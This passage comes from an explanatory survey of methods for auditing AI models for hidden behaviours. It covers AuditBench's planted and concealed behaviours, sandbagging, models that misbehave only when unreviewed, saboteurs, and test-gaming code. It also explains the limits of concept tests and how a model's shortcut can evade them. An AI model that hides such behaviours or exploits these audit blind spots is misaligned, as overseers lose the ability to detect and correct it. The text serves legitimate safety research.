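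One model and four teams are too few to give a reliable detection rate, and a team that has learned the answer can't repeat the game blind. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a study of models that deliberately do badly on tests, had the same problem. Its researchers say they couldn't estimate detection rates with ten models and one team of auditors. Several techniques, including SAEs, looked promising only after the game had ended, when the investigators were no longer blind. The researchers also judged that people were still better at detection than agents.

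An agent can start afresh on every run, so researchers can repeat the search for planted behaviours as often as they like. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes an agent that holds hundreds of probing conversations in parallel and found 7 of 10 planted behaviours.

### Fifty-six models with something to find

AuditBench has 14 planted behaviours. One model withholds information from users who might harm animals, another subtly favours Russia's interests when it discusses policy, and another becomes much peppier as a conversation goes on. The researchers planted each behaviour in Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available language model, in two ways. They trained one version on 3,000 conversations that demonstrate the behaviour and 3,000 ordinary ones, and the other on 40,000 invented documents about evaluations in which the behaviour came to light.

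Many of these models described their behaviour when asked directly, which would make an audit too easy. The researchers therefore used software to provoke such admissions, rewrote the replies to remove them, and trained the models on the rewritten versions. In half the models, the training also penalised the original admissions, which made them even rarer. The researchers planted each of 14 behaviours in two ways and concealed it in two ways, which gave 56 models. All 56 still showed their planted behaviour more than the original Llama did.

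The investigator is Claude Haiku 4.5, a language model that can chat with the target model and, in most conditions, use one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens (words or parts of words), it submits up to ten guesses. A second language model counts the run as a success if any guess captures the planted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the investigator 16 times on each target model with each of 13 sets of tools.

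Prefilling, one of the tools, forces the target's reply to begin with chosen words, such as "my real goal is to". The researchers tested prefilling, user sampling and text completion in two forms. In the plain form, the agent writes each prompt itself; in the "scaffolded" form, another language model writes 20 or 100 varied prompts, runs them all and returns the results. Petri, an existing auditing tool, holds long conversations based on a standard set of scenarios.

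| Tools in addition to chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, scaffolded | 58.0% |
| User sampling, scaffolded | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, scaffolded | 51.6% |
| The same three, plain | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Petri summaries | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The plain tools added nothing, partly because the agent rarely used them well. In two thirds of the runs that offered text completion, it never called the tool. When it used prefilling, it often chose an opening that the model would probably have produced anyway.

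The scaffolded tools did much better, but they had advantages besides variety. The token limit doesn't count tool outputs, so an agent with a scaffolded tool sees far more of the target's text under the same limit. The model that writes the prompts is also told that the planted behaviour isn't toxic and relates to general worries about AI safety. This narrows the search considerably, and an auditor of a real model wouldn't have that information.

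How the researchers planted the behaviour mattered as much as the choice of tool. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest models, which had learned the behaviour from documents and had the milder concealment training. It succeeded in 22.2% of runs on the hardest models, which had learned the behaviour from conversations and had the stronger concealment training. On those models, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

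Scaffolded text completion found the behaviour in 86.6% and 82.6% of runs on the two groups of models trained on documents. Its overall rate was 58.0%, which implies only about 31% for the models trained on conversations if all four groups count equally. So nearly all its advantage came from models trained on thousands of documents describing their own fault, and a tool that prompts for more text is well suited to bringing out such descriptions. A model that develops a fault by accident has not been trained on documents like these.

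### What the interpretability tools added

Five of the tools use the model's internal state. An SAE lists the active features, activation oracles describe the activations in words, and the logit lens shows which words a middle layer would predict. Two steering tools add a direction to the activations while the model writes, one to make it more honest and one to imitate the effect of a prefill. The table gives the average change in success rate, in percentage points, from adding one of the five.

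| How the model learned the behaviour | Milder concealment | Stronger concealment |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | +6.7 | −3.5 |
| Conversations | about 0 | −3.8 |

The averages combine tools with very different results. In the top left cell, honesty steering scored 11 percentage points below chat alone, so the other four tools averaged about 51%, compared with 40.2% for chat. Activation oracles and prefill steering were the strongest. Honesty steering lowered the score because it made models admit to faults they didn't have, and the agent then spent its time on false leads.

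SAEs gave little benefit overall but helped in one case. One model expresses scepticism about AI regulation, but only when the conversation turns to specific laws. The agent found this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 with the SAE, which listed features related to AI governance and criticism of government. It succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles and in 15 with each of two of the scaffolded tools. The researchers had tuned their tools on this model and 11 others, which makes the result weaker evidence.

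The SAE's design also makes it harder to find anything unfamiliar. Its developers trained it on the original Llama, so it may have no feature for a tendency that later training introduced. Another language model also removes features that seem generic or have no meaningful description, so the agent would never see a feature that people couldn't name.

Agents often had useful evidence but still failed to identify the planted behaviour. One planted behaviour is to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing code that passes only the given test cases. The SAE listed features about the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent went on asking general questions about puzzles and code. For the model that grows more and more enthusiastic, Petri's summaries described the change directly, but the agent mistook it for flattery. Sheshadri and colleagues call this failure to use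 the evidence the tool-to-agent gap. They point out that it is easy to verify a hypothesis but hard to find the right one among so many, and they expect that the gap may narrow as agents improve.

### Fine-tuning a few parameters

Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, tried a way round the search for the right prompt. They reasoned that a model that already has a tendency should need little further training to show it openly. An auditor writes a few hundred blatant examples of a suspected behaviour, then trains the model on them while allowing only a random fraction $p$ of its adjustable weights to change. A language model scores how strongly the behaviour appears in answers to new prompts. The measure is

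$$R = \frac{e(M_{t,p}, D)}{e(M_{t,1}, D)}$$

where $e(M_{t,p}, D)$ is the score after $t$ training steps on the examples $D$, and the denominator is the score when all the weights can change. Suppose a model scores 80 after full training and 60 after training on 5% of the weights. Its $R$ is 0.75. If another model scores 80 and 8, its $R$ is 0.10, and the first model is the one to suspect.

Kane and colleagues tested this on five small models that misbehave only when their standing instructions say that nobody will review the answers. One ignores dangers, so when a user who hasn't exercised for 12 years asks where to stay before a marathon next month, it recommends a hotel near the start line. Each model had a control that always behaves well. Ten attempts to make the models reveal the behaviour, with 100 answers each, did not distinguish the misbehaving models from their controls. Training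 on 5% of the weights did so for all five behaviours, without the instructions that trigger them.

The researchers also trained each of the five models on examples of every behaviour. Four learned their own behaviour much more readily than the other behaviours. The exception was the model that stops partway through a list of tasks. None of the five learned to do this well, including the one that already did it, so a low score can simply mean that the behaviour is hard to teach.

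The researchers also tested the method on smaller versions of the AuditBench models, which others had built. Only 7 of the 13 models they screened showed the planted behaviour clearly enough to be included, and the method separated all seven from the original model. The six excluded models include the one that favours Russia and one that promotes itself, both of which Sheshadri and colleagues describe as subtle, so the success rate covers only the more obvious behaviours. The examples the researchers used didn't match the planted behaviour exactly. For scepticism about AI laws, they used answers that dismissed safety checks and argued for releasing AI systems quickly. An auditor's guess can apparently be somewhat wrong and still work, though the researchers knew the planted behaviour when they chose a related topic.

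They also tried the method on tendencies that nobody had planted. Qwen3.6-35B, an open model, sometimes claims to have run code when it can't run any, and other researchers had needed a large automated search to find prompts that trigger this. With 5% of the weights trained, $R$ was 0.64 for this behaviour and 0.00 for lashing out at the user or recommending hard drugs. This result on a real flaw is encouraging, but developers usually train models not to abuse users or promote drugs, which alone may make these two behaviours harder to teach. A fairer control would be another kind of false claim that the model isn't known to make.

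Gemma3-27b, another open model, tends to express distress after several turns of conversation. It needed fewer weights to learn this than to learn to answer in Greek or to mention birds in almost every sentence, neither of which safety training would discourage. One section of the study gives 15% to 25% as the share of weights that was enough, and another gives 5%, apparently for the same model and examples.

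The fraction of weights is hard to choose. If it is too small, the model learns nothing, and if it is too large, the control also learns the behaviour. The best range was 3% to 10% for most of the small models, 10% to 50% for laziness, and 10% to 20% for the AuditBench models. An auditor who tries many fractions and looks for any gap will sometimes find one by chance, and Kane and colleagues haven't established how often the method gives false positives or misses a behaviour.

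The method removes the need to know the trigger, as Kane and colleagues say, but the auditor still needs a list of suspected behaviours, because each run tests one set of examples. A behaviour that nobody suspects goes untested. The runs on the small models took about 18 minutes each on average, so testing 100 behaviours at eight fractions would take about 230 hours on one processor, before any controls.

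### Whether the scores measure discovery

A high success rate shows discovery only if the agent worked out the answer from evidence. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* examines this for an agent that explains what the parts of a small language model do. The paper compares the agent's explanations with those in six published analyses. The agent looked competitive, but so did a baseline that read a fixed set of results once and ran no experiments.

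One analysis examines how a model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". When the researchers asked Claude Opus 4.1, the agent's language model, about that work without giving it any data, it listed the exact positions of the parts involved. The memorisation was easy to miss because it hadn't mentioned recognising the task during the experiments and its explanations mostly used different terms from the original. For another task, it guessed an explanation similar to the published one.

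To test whether the agent was recalling answers or reasoning from the evidence, the researchers mixed shuffled results with the experimental ones. Accuracy hardly changed until more than 70% of the results were shuffled, then fell sharply. The agent therefore did use the evidence, although it might have handled moderate noise either by recalling the answer or by working it out despite the noise.

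The published answers were also sometimes wrong. An earlier study had described one component as attending to the previous word. On 150 passages of ordinary text, that word received the most attention only 42% of the time, so an agent that reported this accurately would have lost points.

AuditBench avoids some of these problems because its researchers planted the behaviours that the agent has to find. Memorisation could still become a problem, since the published paper lists all 14 behaviours and the invented name, PRISM-4, that every target model uses, and a language model trained after publication might connect the two. Informed guessing is already a risk because the agent has ten guesses and some behaviours, such as flattering the user, are well-known concerns about language models. Researchers could test for these risks by asking the agent for ten guesses before it has any access to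 the model, and by giving it tool outputs from a different model to see whether its success rate falls.

A model can have odd behaviours beyond the ones researchers planted. After running the agents, Sheshadri and colleagues had a language model scan 11,060 transcripts for odd behaviour that they hadn't planted. In about a fifth of them, the target finished its answer and then wrote the user's next message as well. Nearly all the cases came from models with the stronger concealment training. The cause was an error in the training data, where 11.2% of the examples on average had a user's message in place of the assistant's reply. The researchers corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated the experiments.

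This is a rare example of an open-ended search finding a real fault that nobody had named, although the fault was very common. The agents couldn't have earned credit for finding it, because success meant naming the planted behaviour. The scan also found other oddities, but the researchers couldn't reproduce them reliably and think they may have been due to chance.

### An auditor who doesn't know whether anything is there

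AuditBench's instructions tell the agent that the model has a planted behaviour and that it should keep looking even if it feels certain it has found the behaviour. A real auditor doesn't know whether there is one. An agent with these instructions would probably also submit a list of guesses about a model with no planted behaviour, so the success rates don't measure how many false alarms it would raise. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) uses more realistic instructions, which say that the model "may have" a planted behaviour and allow the answer that it has none. But they also tell the auditor to commit to the most likely behaviour even if the evidence is weak.

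*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) did include sound models. A person working with an auditing agent identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and didn't flag the two harmless ones. Two harmless models are too few to establish a low false alarm rate, since an auditor who wrongly flags 30% of sound models would still clear both about half the time. The saboteurs also weren't trained to hide their behaviour, so they were easier to catch than the AuditBench models.

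These behaviours, like the planted image triggers, may be easier to find than natural ones, even when the model conceals them. Sheshadri and colleagues note that such narrow training changes a small, interpretable part of a model's internal state, whereas a flaw that develops throughout training may be more diffuse. Their benchmark, like the one for vision agents, contains only behaviours that people can describe, because the software that wrote the training conversations and the language model that marks the guesses both work from a written description.

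## What passing a finite set of concept tests proves

Suppose the engineer tests her knee X-ray model for 50 concepts and finds that it relies on joint space and bony growths and on nothing improper. She has evidence about those 50 concepts. Whether she also has evidence that the model is free of shortcuts depends on a short argument:

1. Her verdict depends only on the test results.
2. Two models can give identical results on every test and differ in whether they rely on a feature that is not on the list.
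3. She therefore reaches the same verdict on both models, and any firm verdict is wrong about one of them.

She may also use what she knows about the hospital, but if that knowledge fits both models equally well, it can't separate them either.

*Post-Audit Mirage* (2026) puts a number on the error. An auditor may approve a model, reject it or decline to decide. If a safe model and a harmful one produce the same audit record, she does each of these with the same probability in both cases. Let $r$ be the probability that she declines. Then

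$$\max\{P_{\text{harm}}(\text{approve}),\ P_{\text{safe}}(\text{reject})\} \ge \frac{1-r}{2}$$

An auditor who declines 20% of the time, approves 50% and rejects 30% will approve the harmful model 50% of the time and reject the safe one 30% of the time. No matter how she splits the other 80% between approving and rejecting, one of the two error rates is at least 40%. The paper presents this as a direct application of standard statistical arguments.

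The argument doesn't show that the two models are equally likely. An engineer who knows that the hospital stamps a tag on its X-rays has reason to suspect that the model relies on the tag, even though her 50 tests gave her no reason to.

### Two models that TCAV can't tell apart

For TCAV, it is easy to construct a pair of models that satisfies the second premise. Kim and colleagues calculate a concept's effect as the dot product of the model's gradient and the concept vector. The last internal layer of a ResNet-50 has 2,048 neurons, so it has 2,048 dimensions. Fifty concept vectors span at most 50 of them, which leaves at least 1,998 dimensions orthogonal (at right angles) to every vector on the list. Pick a direction $u$ of length 1 from those dimensions and build a second model whose class score is

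$$h'(a) = h(a) + c\,(u \cdot a)$$

where $a$ is the layer's activations and $c$ is any number. For each concept vector $v_i$,

$$\nabla h'(a) \cdot v_i = \nabla h(a) \cdot v_i + c\,(u \cdot v_i) = \nabla h(a) \cdot v_i$$

because $u \cdot v_i = 0$. Every derivative is the same for both models on every image, so every TCAV score is the same too. But if a hospital tag moves the activations in the direction $u$, the second model relies on the tag, and $c$ can make that reliance as strong as we like.

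In the three-neuron example that introduced TCAV, the concept vector was (0.6, 0, 0.8) and the gradient was (0.4, −0.1, 0.2), so the derivative along the concept vector was 0.40. With $u$ = (0, 1, 0) and $c$ = 5, the term added to the class score is 5 times the second neuron's activation. The gradient becomes (0.4, 4.9, 0.2), but the derivative is still 0.24 + 0 + 0.16 = 0.40. If a tag raises the second neuron's activation by 2, the added term raises the class score by 10.

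The result is exact only if each concept has a single vector. With the usual 500 refits per concept, 50 concepts give 25,000 slightly different vectors, which may span all 2,048 dimensions. A large $c$ would then make the scores vary more from run to run, and some concepts might stop being significant, but a small $c$ would probably go unnoticed.

No amount of refitting exposes another construction, in which the second model has an extra unit that stays at zero, with zero gradient, unless the tag is in the image. The two models compute exactly the same thing on images without the tag, so no test that runs them only on such images can tell them apart, whichever layer or explanation method the auditor chooses. The trojans that Casper and colleagues planted behaved much like this. Methods that inspect a model's weights or synthesise new images could still find the extra unit.

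Real models are easier cases than these. A term that doesn't help predict the label doesn't reduce the training loss, so most of the 1,998 directions probably have little effect on the output. But a tag that accompanies arthritis does help predict the label. Real features also tend to correlate with listed ones. If the tag's direction has a cosine similarity of 0.3 with the vector for "dark exposure", and $c$ is 2, the derivative for dark exposure rises by 0.6 on every image, which might raise its score enough to make the engineer curious.

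This did not happen with the tag and the stripes that Adebayo and colleagues planted. TCAV also missed the blur they planted, even when they tested for blur specifically.

### Testing more concepts

An auditor could test more concepts. In a 2,048-dimensional layer, no direction is orthogonal to all of 2,048 linearly independent concept vectors, so the derivatives along those vectors determine the whole gradient at each image. However, TCAV scores keep only the sign of each derivative, so the auditor would have to examine the derivatives themselves. Running 2,048 tests at the 5% level would also produce about 100 false alarms. A stricter threshold would reduce that number but miss weaker effects.

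A longer list also needs labelled examples of each concept, and the choice of examples can change the explanation. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues explained one network, which recognises 365 kinds of scene, using two collections of labelled photographs, ADE20k and Pascal. One simple method predicts the network's output from the concepts in the image. Its explanation for "hockey arena" included the ice rink and the goal with ADE20k, but "plaything" and "road" with Pascal. Another method names individual neurons, and it gave 60 of the 123 neurons very different names with the two collections. One neuron was "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal.

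The TCAV comparison covered 32 concepts, with one vector for each concept from each of the two collections. Each vector recognised its concept reasonably well, but the average cosine similarity between the two versions was below 0.1, where 1 means the same direction. Many directions can separate the same two sets of points in a space with hundreds of dimensions, so this doesn't prove that the TCAV scores would disagree. It does mean that a report of a test for chairs is incomplete unless it names the collection that the chair vector came from.

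Some concepts may also be harder to learn than the class they are meant to explain. Explaining "bathroom" by "toilet" and "bathtub" assumes that the network recognises the objects first. Ramaswamy and colleagues trained simple classifiers for concepts and for scenes, and found the concepts much harder to learn, with a median score of 7.6% compared with 37.5% for scenes. All five concepts that one method used to explain "bathroom" were harder to learn than "bathroom" itself. A network may therefore recognise the room by something simpler that isn't in the concept set.

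People also have trouble with long lists of concepts. In an experiment with 125 online participants, those who checked images for 8 concepts recognised 72% of the concepts present, while those who checked for 32 recognised 57% and took 46 seconds per image instead of 17. Given a choice of 4 to 64 concepts, 82% preferred 8, 16 or 32. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend no more than 32 concepts in an explanation.

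That limit applies only to explanations that people read. An auditor could use software to test thousands of concepts and read only the ones that stand out, as Angus Nicolson did in the trojan competition, though he had a clean network for comparison. A longer list is better, but it still covers only features for which somebody can supply words or examples.

### Measuring what the concepts leave out

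An auditor could also measure how much of the model's behaviour her concepts account for. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that a set of ten concepts with high TCAV scores may still be insufficient to explain the predictions. They define a completeness score:

$$\eta_f = \frac{\sup_g P\left[y = \arg\max_{y'} h_{y'}(g(v_c(x)))\right] - a_r}{P\left[y = \arg\max_{y'} f_{y'}(x)\right] - a_r}$$

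Here $v_c(x)$ lists how strongly each concept is present in the input $x$, and $g$ is a small network trained to rebuild the model's internal state from that list. The rest of the model, $h$, then predicts the label. The numerator is the accuracy that the concepts alone can achieve, minus the accuracy of random guessing, $a_r$. The denominator is the same difference for the full model $f$. A score of 1 means that the concepts alone can match the full model's accuracy.

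The completeness score can be very sensitive to a missing concept. Suppose a model has several independent on/off features and answers "yes" if an odd number are on. Anyone who knows all but one of the features can only guess the answer, so completeness is 0. A TCAV score might miss all of these features, since none has a consistent effect by itself.

On film reviews, Yeh and colleagues found four concepts with a completeness of 0.97 for a network that was right 90% of the time. If guessing is right 50% of the time, the concepts alone give an accuracy of about 88.8%, a loss of 1.2 percentage points, or about 150 of the 12,500 test reviews. The completeness score is the same whether that loss is scattered at random or falls entirely on reviews with one peculiar feature.

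Suppose a knee model chooses between five grades with an accuracy of 0.90, where guessing would give 0.20, and 1% of X-rays carry a tag that decides the grade. If predictions from the listed concepts are as accurate as the model on ordinary X-rays and wrong on every tagged one, their accuracy is at least 0.89. Completeness, the ratio of the two accuracies after subtracting the guessing rate from each, is then at least 0.69/0.70, or about 0.986, even though the listed concepts explain none of the model's grades on tagged X-rays.

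The score can even improve when the tag causes errors, because it compares predictions with the correct labels, not with the model's output. If the tag makes the model misgrade that 1% and the concepts lead to the right grade, the concepts' accuracy is 0.91 and the completeness is 1.01.

Yeh and colleagues also define a completeness score for each class, which helps when a shortcut is concentrated in one class. If the tagged X-rays are 1% of the total but 10% of the most severe grade, accuracy for that grade could fall by ten points.

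Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, compare the concepts with the model's own output instead. In their framework, as in a sparse autoencoder, a decoder rebuilds the model's internal state from the concept values. They prove that

$$\text{MCE} \le \text{FE} \le L_g \cdot \text{RE}$$

RE is the error in the rebuilt state, and FE is the output error when the model runs on that state. MCE is the smallest output error that any function of the concept values could achieve. $L_g$ limits how fast the output can change as the state changes. If an auditor can rebuild the state accurately, her concepts therefore retain nearly everything the output depends on.

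All these errors are root-mean-square averages over a chosen set of inputs. If the output is off by 1.0 on one input in 10,000 and exact on the rest, the error is $\sqrt{1/10{,}000}$, or 0.01. If the chosen set contains no tagged X-rays, even an error of 0 doesn't show how the model responds to tags. An auditor could also get a perfect score without explaining anything, by counting each of the 2,048 neurons as a concept and rebuilding the state exactly, without being able to name any of them.

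An auditor can also use the individual errors from the same calculation to choose which X-rays to examine. The X-rays for which the concepts predict the model's output worst are the most likely to involve something she didn't list.

### Forcing predictions through named concepts

A concept bottleneck model should keep unlisted features from affecting the label, but they can still affect it through concept leakage or when one of the model's concept predictors relies on the wrong part of the image.

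Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, tested this on photographs of birds with 112 labelled attributes, such as tail colour. They blacked out either the part of the bird that an attribute describes or a different part, and measured how far the prediction for that attribute moved on a scale from 0 to 1. It moved by 0.113 on average when they covered the relevant part and by 0.107 when they covered an irrelevant one. In their example, the model still predicted the tail's colour with the tail hidden, which they attribute to the colour of the body and head. On photographs of everyday objects, the average changes were 0.144 and 0.095, so those predictions depended somewhat more on the relevant part.

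Raman and colleagues think newer designs may reduce the problem, since their predictions change less when an irrelevant part disappears. On the birds, however, one such design's prediction moved by 0.007 when they covered an irrelevant part and by 0.008 when they covered the relevant one. The design's stability doesn't make it trustworthy, because its prediction barely changes even when the relevant part is covered.

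A network can confuse concepts that are correlated in its training data. In *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models*, Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher trained networks on artificial scenes in which a ring (torus) and a many-sided ball (icosphere) always appeared together, then tested the networks on scenes where each shape appeared independently. The networks recognised the ring with 99.5% accuracy and the ball with 43.1%, so they had learned the ring and used it to predict both. With the full training data, accuracy on the ball began to drop only when the correlation reached about 0.9, but with less data it began to drop at lower correlations.

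Raman and colleagues prove that such substitutes can be accurate. Suppose that $s$ known concepts each indicate an unknown one with an error of at most $\alpha$, and that each indication is available in at least a share $\beta$ of the images. Then some predictor that never looks at the unknown concept has an error of at most

$$\epsilon \le \alpha + (1-\beta)^s$$

The second term is the chance that no indication is available, assuming the indications occur independently. With three indications, $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\beta = 0.6$, the error is at most 0.05 + 0.064, or about 11%. An accurate concept predictor may therefore have learned nothing about its concept.

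If tagged X-rays often show narrow joints, a "joint space" predictor could learn to respond to the tag. The doctor would then see a reasonable-looking value labeled "joint space" and no sign of the shortcut. She can at least compare that value with the X-ray and notice when it is wrong, which she can't do with the engineer's ResNet-50. But someone still has to check each concept predictor for features that nobody listed.

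Some remedies for leakage make it easier for a shortcut to affect the predicted label. Sinha and Zhang describe designs that add a side channel, which also gives the label predictor information directly from the image. This makes the concepts less likely to carry hidden information, but it lets a tag affect the label without passing through them. None of the ten designs they compare addresses all six properties they consider, which include leakage, robustness to altered inputs, and whether concepts correspond to the right content in the image.

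### Counting failures instead of concepts

An auditor can avoid the need for a list by sampling the model's behaviour and counting failures, whatever their cause. If the model fails at a rate $p$, the probability of seeing no failures in $n$ independent cases is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate for which that probability is still at least 5% is

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 3,000 cases without a failure, the auditor can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. A hospital that takes 50,000 knee X-rays a year could still have up to about 50 failures.

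Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses this kind of calculation to ask when a clean result is informative. Ruling out a 1% failure rate with 95% confidence takes 299 cases without a failure, and many existing tests of language models use more than that. For rarer failures, a clean result is weak evidence. Suppose an auditor thinks a model is equally likely to fail once in 1,000 cases or once in 2,000. After 520 cases without a failure, the probability she assigns to the higher rate falls only from 50% to about 43%. If the two rates were 1% and 0.5%, it would fall to about 7%.

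Kaur also shows that a more discriminating test can replace a larger sample. If a procedure provokes a failure in 90% of attempts on a bad model and 10% on a good one, one attempt without a failure gives as much evidence as about 4,400 ordinary prompts at a failure rate of 0.1%. Pasting a hospital tag onto clean X-rays is such a procedure, but an auditor can use it only after thinking of the tag.

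The bound covers only failures that the auditor can recognise, so it misses reliance on a tag when that reliance leads to right answers. It also applies only to cases like those in the sample, so it no longer holds when the hospital redesigns its tags or another hospital adopts the model. The bound assumes independent cases, and 3,000 X-rays of 1,000 patients don't meet that assumption.

*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) bounds the probability that the next case will show a kind of failure nobody has seen before, which is closer to what the engineer wants. It starts from an estimate that I. J. Good published in 1953, which divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of cases. Kinds seen only once suggest that there are others that haven't appeared yet. If 2,000 test sessions turned up 12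 kinds of failure, 5 of them only once, the estimate is 5/2,000, or 0.25%.

A developer who checks such a figure every day and stops on the first good day tends to stop too early. The new method gives an upper limit that remains valid whenever she stops. On records of real sessions with coding agents, this limit was tighter than simpler ones based on the 1953 estimate. The method also works when the test cases come from a different distribution, if the difference is known, and when a cheap automated judge sometimes mislabels failures. It still needs a reliable way to identify failures in at least some of the cases.

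### Estimating what two auditors missed

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching and marking some, then checking how many of a second catch carry a mark. Auditors can do the same with faults. Suppose one auditor finds 12 faults in a model and another, working independently, finds 10, with 6 in common. The second auditor found half of the first one's faults, so she probably found about half of all faults, and her 10 suggest a total of 20:

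$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m} = \frac{12 \times 10}{6} = 20$$

Together they found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16, so about 4 remain unseen.

This estimate assumes that each auditor is as likely to find one fault as another. Suppose instead that a model has 20 faults, 10 easy and 10 hard, and that each auditor finds each easy fault with probability 0.9 and each hard one with probability 0.1. On average, each auditor finds 10 faults and about 8.2 are found by both, so the estimated total is about 12. Together they have found nearly 12, so they would conclude that almost no faults are left, when about 8 remain.

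The estimate doesn't include any kind of fault that neither auditor can find. Suppose the model in the first example also has 30 faults involving faint textures, which neither auditor can see. The counts are still 12, 10 and 6, and the estimate is still 20, though the true total is 50. No calculation from the three counts can reveal the other 30, for the same reason that TCAV can't distinguish the two models above.

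Software auditors are especially likely to share a blind spot. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) measures a second reviewer's contribution as the probability of catching what the first one missed. If the first misses 20% of faults, the second catches 80% of those when both miss 4% of all faults, but only 10% when both miss 18%. In the paper's numerical study, a second agent from the same model family contributes little, but the study's inputs are assumed rather than measured. Running one agent many times doesn't help much either if it tends to stop at one cause on every run.

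For the same reason, a run of empty searches is weak evidence that nothing is left to find. *Context Engineering* (2026), which applies capture-recapture to the review of AI-assisted work, describes a four-round audit. The first round found 16 distinct faults, the second 3 more and the third none, but the fourth found 2 edge cases. The paper concludes that two or three structured passes catch nearly all defects. One project can't establish that, and all four rounds could have missed the same defects.

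### What an audit report can claim

A passed audit still has value, which depends on how often the tests would have caught a shortcut if there had been one. Suppose the engineer thinks there is a 10% chance that her model relies on a shortcut. If her tests would catch 75% of shortcuts and never raise a false alarm, a clean result lowers that chance to 2.7%. If they would catch only 15%, it falls to 8.6%. Without the detection rate, readers of an audit report can't tell how much a clean result should reassure them.

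A report can honestly state four things:

- The concepts tested, with the examples that defined them, the layers, and the images used. As the two photograph collections showed, the name of a concept isn't enough.
- The detection rate on planted controls. The auditor can plant artifacts in copies of the model and have colleagues who don't know what they are run the same tests. Even if they find all 12 of 12, the rate could be as low as 78% at 95% confidence, and it holds only for shortcuts like the planted ones.
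- The unexplained remainder, which is how far the listed concepts fall short of reproducing the model's output. The worst class and the worst individual images belong beside the average.
- The results on outside data, preferably from hospitals with different equipment and habits, because a shortcut that the hospitals share would survive.

She could add the failure bound, with a description of the cases it covers. She can't claim that the model has no shortcuts.

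Several papers from 2026 recommend parts of such a report. Kaur wants evaluators to state, before they run the test, which claims their sample size can support. *The Mask Is Not the Model* (2026) audits whether a model's output at one point in a sequence stays the same when later inputs change. It accepts a clean verdict only if the audit also detects a planted violation in the same loaded copy of the model. This check used 24 existing injected violations, and without it the researchers would have published three false clean verdicts on models that had not loaded properly. They also list every model they tried and failed to audit, because leaving those out would exaggerate the audit's coverage.

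Some of those models wouldn't run on ordinary hardware, and the paper suggests that the organisations that release models should issue the certificates, since they can run them. That solves the access problem, but it makes the tests more likely to miss whatever the developer missed. A developer who never noticed the tag while collecting the X-rays is a poor choice to list the concepts to test or the artifacts to plant. An outside auditor could choose the controls and keep them secret while the developer runs the tests.
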